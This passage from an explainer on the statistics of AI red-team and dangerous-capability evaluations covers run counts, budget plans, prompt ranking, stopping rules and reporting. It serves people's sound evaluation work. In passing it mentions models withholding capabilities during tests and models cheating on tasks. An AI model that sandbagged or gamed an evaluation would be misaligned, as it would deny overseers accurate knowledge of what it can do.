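or about 1 in 10,000. To show at 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than this, an evaluator who sees only failures needs enough runs, n, that a model at the limit would fail them all at most 5% of the time. Since 1 − p is 0.99^(1/100), the condition is

0.99^(n/100) = 0.05, so n = 100 × log 0.05 ÷ log 0.99,

which rounds up to 29,808 runs. The ratio of the two logarithms is about 298, whatever the size of the campaign. So for a 1% limit, the evaluator needs about 300 failed runs for every attempt the attacker could make. Looser limits are much cheaper to support:

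| Attempts in the campaign | Runs for a 1% limit | Runs for a 10% limit | Runs for a 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 29 | 5 |
| 10 | 2,981 | 285 | 44 |
| 100 | 29,808 | 2,844 | 433 |
| 1,000 | 298,073 | 28,434 | 4,322 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to eight sets of safety prompts. Seven are large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100. None is large enough to rule out 1 in 1,000, which takes about 2,995 prompts, as the largest set has 2,100.

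For short tasks, 30,000 runs are feasible. Bjarnason and colleagues made 60,000 coding runs with 25.58 billion tokens, or about 430,000 tokens per run. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and took 15.4 hours. At that rate, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million and take 19 days, even with 1,000 running at once. A large developer could perhaps pay for that once, but not for every task, model version and sampling setting. Over 30,000 runs, a grader that wrongly accepted one failure in 10,000 would produce about three false successes. A model with half the permitted success rate would have less than a one-in-four chance of completing 29,808 runs without a success.

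It takes far fewer runs to show that a model is over the limit than to show that it is under it. If its success rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, 500 runs would produce at least one success only about 5% of the time, so one genuine success in 500 planned runs is strong evidence that the rate is higher. But 500 failures are still consistent with a 45% chance of success over the group's 100 attempts. An evaluator with a realistic budget should therefore spend it on trying to find a success.

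### A plan for 1,000 runs

Suppose the evaluator can afford the equivalent of 1,000 full runs on ten simulated networks, the hardest of which resembles the real target. With 50 runs at a time and 15 hours per run, this takes about two weeks. The evaluator might divide the budget like this:

| Step | Full runs or equivalent | Main error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot over sampling settings | 200 | Testing at settings that hide the capability |
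| More runs on unsolved networks | 300 | Missing a rare success |
| Branching from states reached | 100 | Hardly ever seeing the late steps attempted |
| Tests at milestones | 100 | Letting one weak step hide skill at the others |
| Training on demonstrations | 100 | Missing a withheld capability |
| Fresh runs from the start | 200 | Overstating how often a success would occur |
| Reading transcripts | Staff time | Counting cheats as successes, or faults in the test as failures |

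The pilot compares four combinations of temperature, truncation and prompt, with five runs of each on every network. Fifty runs per combination are enough to identify one that almost never works, but not to reliably distinguish a 50% success rate from a 40% one. In that case the worse combination would come out ahead roughly one time in six, and choosing it would lower the success rate by only ten percentage points.

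Suppose the model solves six networks at least once in the pilot and never solves the other four. The next 300 runs go to those four, at the best setting, because more runs on the six would mainly measure how reliably the model solves them. This follows Kazdan and colleagues' rule of giving runs to the tasks with the fewest successes, but adds a cap of 75 per network so that an impossible one can't use up all the runs. After 75 failures on a network, the model's success rate on it could still be as high as 3.9%.

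Suppose 12 of the 75 failed runs on the hardest network got halfway. The evaluator restores the halfway state from each of those 12 runs and makes 15 continuations from it, which takes about as much compute as 90 full runs. If a run that gets halfway goes on to succeed 5% of the time, the 180 continuations will almost certainly include a success, while 90 new full runs would include one only about half the time. Using 12 states instead of one reduces the risk that every continuation starts from a state that can't lead to success.

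Milestone tests cover the stages that no run has reached and show which step is holding the model back. A developer can then judge how much a better model or a human helper would change the result. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out how to divide the tests if the agent fails them all. In the limit of rare risks, the best plan gives equal numbers of tests to the milestones in every stretch that a campaign would rarely complete, and almost none to those in stretches that it would nearly always complete. An agent that can save its progress before an easy last step will probably get past that step eventually, so failures on that step are only weakly reassuring.

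Milestones can reduce the sample size needed to support a limit, but the saving comes entirely from untested assumptions, such as that the attacker can't skip a milestone. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, eight failures at each of four milestones formally support the same 1% limit over 100 complete attempts as 29,808 failed full runs. If the attacker instead keeps all progress, a 1% limit over just 100 attempts at single steps takes about 360 failures. The evaluator should report any such limit as conditional on these assumptions, next to the much weaker one from full runs.

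For the training check, the evaluator trains a copy of the model on correct solutions to similar attacks and runs it 100 times. In AISI's contest, such training stopped models from withholding their capabilities. It can also teach a model new skills, so the evaluator should leave solutions to the unsolved networks out of the training data.

If any of these steps finds a success, the evaluator makes 200 fresh runs of the original model from the start, at a setting chosen beforehand. If three succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate is 0.3% to 4.3%, so the group's chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is between about 27% and 99%. Even the low end is far above the 1% limit. If none succeeds, the group's chance could still be as high as 78%, and an attacker who can save and restore states could run the same search as the evaluator.

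The evaluator should read transcripts after each step, because a broken tool that goes unnoticed until the end wastes the whole budget. They should read every apparent success, in case the model cheated, and a random sample of the failures. Reading 60 failures gives a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a fault that affects 5% of failures. Failures caused by such faults aren't evidence that the model lacks the capability. If the model refused to start in 30 of the 75 runs on one network, only 45 valid failures remain, and the highest success rate not ruled out rises from 3.9% to 6.4%.

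If no step finds a success, the developer still can't claim a 1% limit from the full runs alone. It could try to block each attacker after ten attempts, which would reduce the number of failures the evaluation needs from 29,808 to 2,981. That works only if attackers can't open new accounts, and it can't work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Which prompts are worth repeating?

Many safety evaluations consist of thousands of short prompts instead of ten long tasks. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested whether a cheap first round can show which prompts to repeat. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, answered 5,694 prompts from AIR-BENCH five times each. In a separate round, they answered every prompt 150 times. Another language model judged the answers:

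| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, first round | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, second round | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer, first round | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer, second round | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer only in the second round | 790 | 214 |

Sampling five answers per prompt gave almost exactly the right average but missed about half of Qwen's failing prompts and more than two thirds of Gemma's.

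Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a classifier on the first round to predict failures from a prompt's meaning and from simple features such as length and reading difficulty. To avoid testing it on near-copies of its training data, they scored each prompt with a version trained without any prompts from the same group. They used the scores to rank the prompts that had produced five safe answers.

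In the second round, 201 of the 493 Qwen prompts ranked in the top tenth (41%) produced an unsafe answer, compared with 16% of all the prompts that had looked safe. For Gemma, the figures were 7.1% and 3.8%. Repeating only the top tenth would have found 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with about 10% for a random tenth. For Qwen, repeating the top tenth takes about 370 extra answers per failing prompt found, compared with about 935 for repeating every prompt that looked safe.

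Ranking prompts by their similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed is much simpler than using the classifier and worked almost as well. It found 2.4 times as many of Qwen's hidden failures as random selection, compared with 2.5 times for the classifier.

An evaluator could also spread the same budget evenly, sampling 15 more answers for every prompt instead of 150 for a tenth of them. That would find 79% of the prompts that fail 10% of the time, but only 14% of those that fail 1% of the time. With 150 answers, a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 78% chance of being found, so concentrating the budget makes most sense when the evaluator is looking for rare failures and has a good ranking of the prompts.

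The judge's mistakes make the number of hidden failures uncertain. It agreed with a human on 80% of 200 answers, and a prompt counted as failing if the judge flagged any of its 150 answers. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 safe answers, 14% of safe prompts would appear to fail, which is close to Qwen's 16%. Gemma's figure was much lower, so false flags were probably rarer than that, at least for its answers. Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low rank doesn't show that a prompt is safe. About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures ranked outside the top tenth.

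### More tasks or more repeats?

If the goal is an average score over many tasks, extra runs of the same tasks soon stop helping. The variance of the average is

(variance between tasks + variance between runs of a task ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks,

and repetition reduces only the second term in the brackets. On 99 Python problems, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that repetition could narrow the uncertainty interval by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. It recommends a pilot with two or three runs per problem, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems. Whether this holds at the higher temperatures common in pass@k tests remains open.

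Repeating a few tasks is still useful because it shows how far to trust the score. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, used 880 programming tasks with five recorded answers each and treated the average over all 4,400 answers as the true score. Limited to 1,100 answers, they drew one for every task and a second for 220 tasks picked at random. If the two answers to a task rarely differ, the answers they didn't draw would probably not change the score much, so the interval around the score can be narrow.

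For 15 of 16 model configurations, their intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 answers drawn at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The advantage mostly disappeared on longer work. When a run could include two complete agent attempts, the intervals were narrower in only 6 of 144 comparisons. The method also estimates an average over a fixed set of tasks, so it wouldn't help find a rare success on one network.

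### Predicting the first unsafe answer

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many answers a model will generate to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. They give each prompt a lower bound on this number and aim for the bounds to hold for 90% of prompts. If a prompt's bound is 50, its first unsafe answer should be the 50th or later.

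A trained model proposes the bounds, and the researchers check them on other prompts. Confirming a bound of 50 takes more than 20 safe answers, so for each prompt they draw either enough answers to check its bound or none. They count a prompt that had a one-in-four chance of selection four times, to represent similar prompts they skipped. They then adjust the bounds until they estimate that no more than 10% of prompts produce an unsafe answer before their bound.

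In the main test, a small Llama model produced about 30 million answers by completing sentences from a set of 99,442, and an automatic classifier labelled the toxic answers. The bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget, while a simpler way of dividing the answers gave invalid bounds at small budgets.

The method doesn't require a prompt's successive answers to be independent, so it could cover an attacker who rewrites a request after each refusal, provided the calibration used the same kind of attack. But a tenth of prompts may still fail earlier than predicted, so the method can't support a limit anywhere near 1%. The 90% figure is an average over all prompts, and it may not hold for those an evaluator picks out because they have the highest bounds. The evaluator also has to set each prompt's budget before seeing any answers to it, because continuing when an answer looks suspicious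 would invalidate the guarantee.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Suppose a model's true success rate is 1%, and an evaluator plans to report "below 1%" after 300 failures in a row. With one set of 300 runs, the evaluator has a 4.9% chance of wrongly reporting "below 1%". If they blame a success on a fault in the setup and start again, up to twice, the chance rises to 14%. With unlimited restarts, they are certain to get 300 failures in a row eventually.

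Stopping at the first success causes the opposite error. If the true rate is 5% and the evaluator reports one success divided by the number of runs so far, the reported rate averages about 16%. The fresh runs in the plan avoid this.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the evaluator fixed the number of runs beforehand. An evaluator who checks a standard test after each of ten equal batches, and stops as soon as the result is significant, has about a 19% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. A confidence sequence avoids this problem by giving an interval after each run, with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore stop at any point, but the interval is wider than an ordinary one for the same number of runs.

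*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) proposes stopping once the estimate is precise enough. It uses Bayesian statistics, in which the conclusion depends on the data and the prior assumptions but not on why the evaluator stopped. This can fail if the model changes during the test or if earlier results determine which tasks come next. The plan above uses earlier results in this way when it gives more runs to unsolved networks, which is another reason to estimate the rate from fresh runs. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that the evaluator still has to choose what difference would matter, and that two tests under the same rule may stop at different points.

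For the 1,000-run plan, the evaluator could write down these rules before the first run:

- Each unsolved network gets at most 75 more runs after the pilot.
- The search on a network ends with the first success that a reader confirms as genuine.
- All 200 fresh runs count, whatever they show.
- The evaluator replaces a run that an infrastructure fault cut short, without looking at how well the model was doing.

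An evaluator who wants to allow for one success when testing the 1-in-10,000 limit also has to decide this at the start, and will then need about 47,200 runs instead of 29,808.

### What a report has to state

Even a result of zero can mean different things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted the challenges solved at pass@30. In its Gemini report, Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded, with the number of attempts depending on the challenge's complexity. Zero out of ten could therefore mean ten failed runs of one task, or 300 failed attempts across ten challenges. A published "0%" may also include a success, since 1 in 400 rounds down to zero.

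For others to interpret a result, the report should give:

- **The threat.** How many attempts the attacker could make, what a failed attempt costs them, and what chance of success would be unacceptable.
- **The counts.** Successes and runs for each task, and any runs left out, with the reasons. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers too rarely give even the number of runs.
- **The conditions.** The model version, temperature, truncation, prompt, tools, safeguards, and limits on tokens and time.
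- **The starting point.** Whether runs began at the start or from a prepared state, and what help that state contained.
- **The search.** How many settings, prompts and branches the evaluator tried before the first success, what they cost, and how many fresh runs followed.
- **The elicitation.** What training the model received, on which examples, and how much it improved.
- **The grading.** What counted as a success, how often the grader was wrong on a checked sample, and how many transcripts people read.
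- **The stopping rule.** What it was, when the evaluator wrote it down, and any departures from it.
- **The uncertainty.** An interval for each rate, including the zeros, and the assumptions behind any extrapolation. No harmful answers to 520 prompts, for example, means a rate of up to 0.57%, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates.
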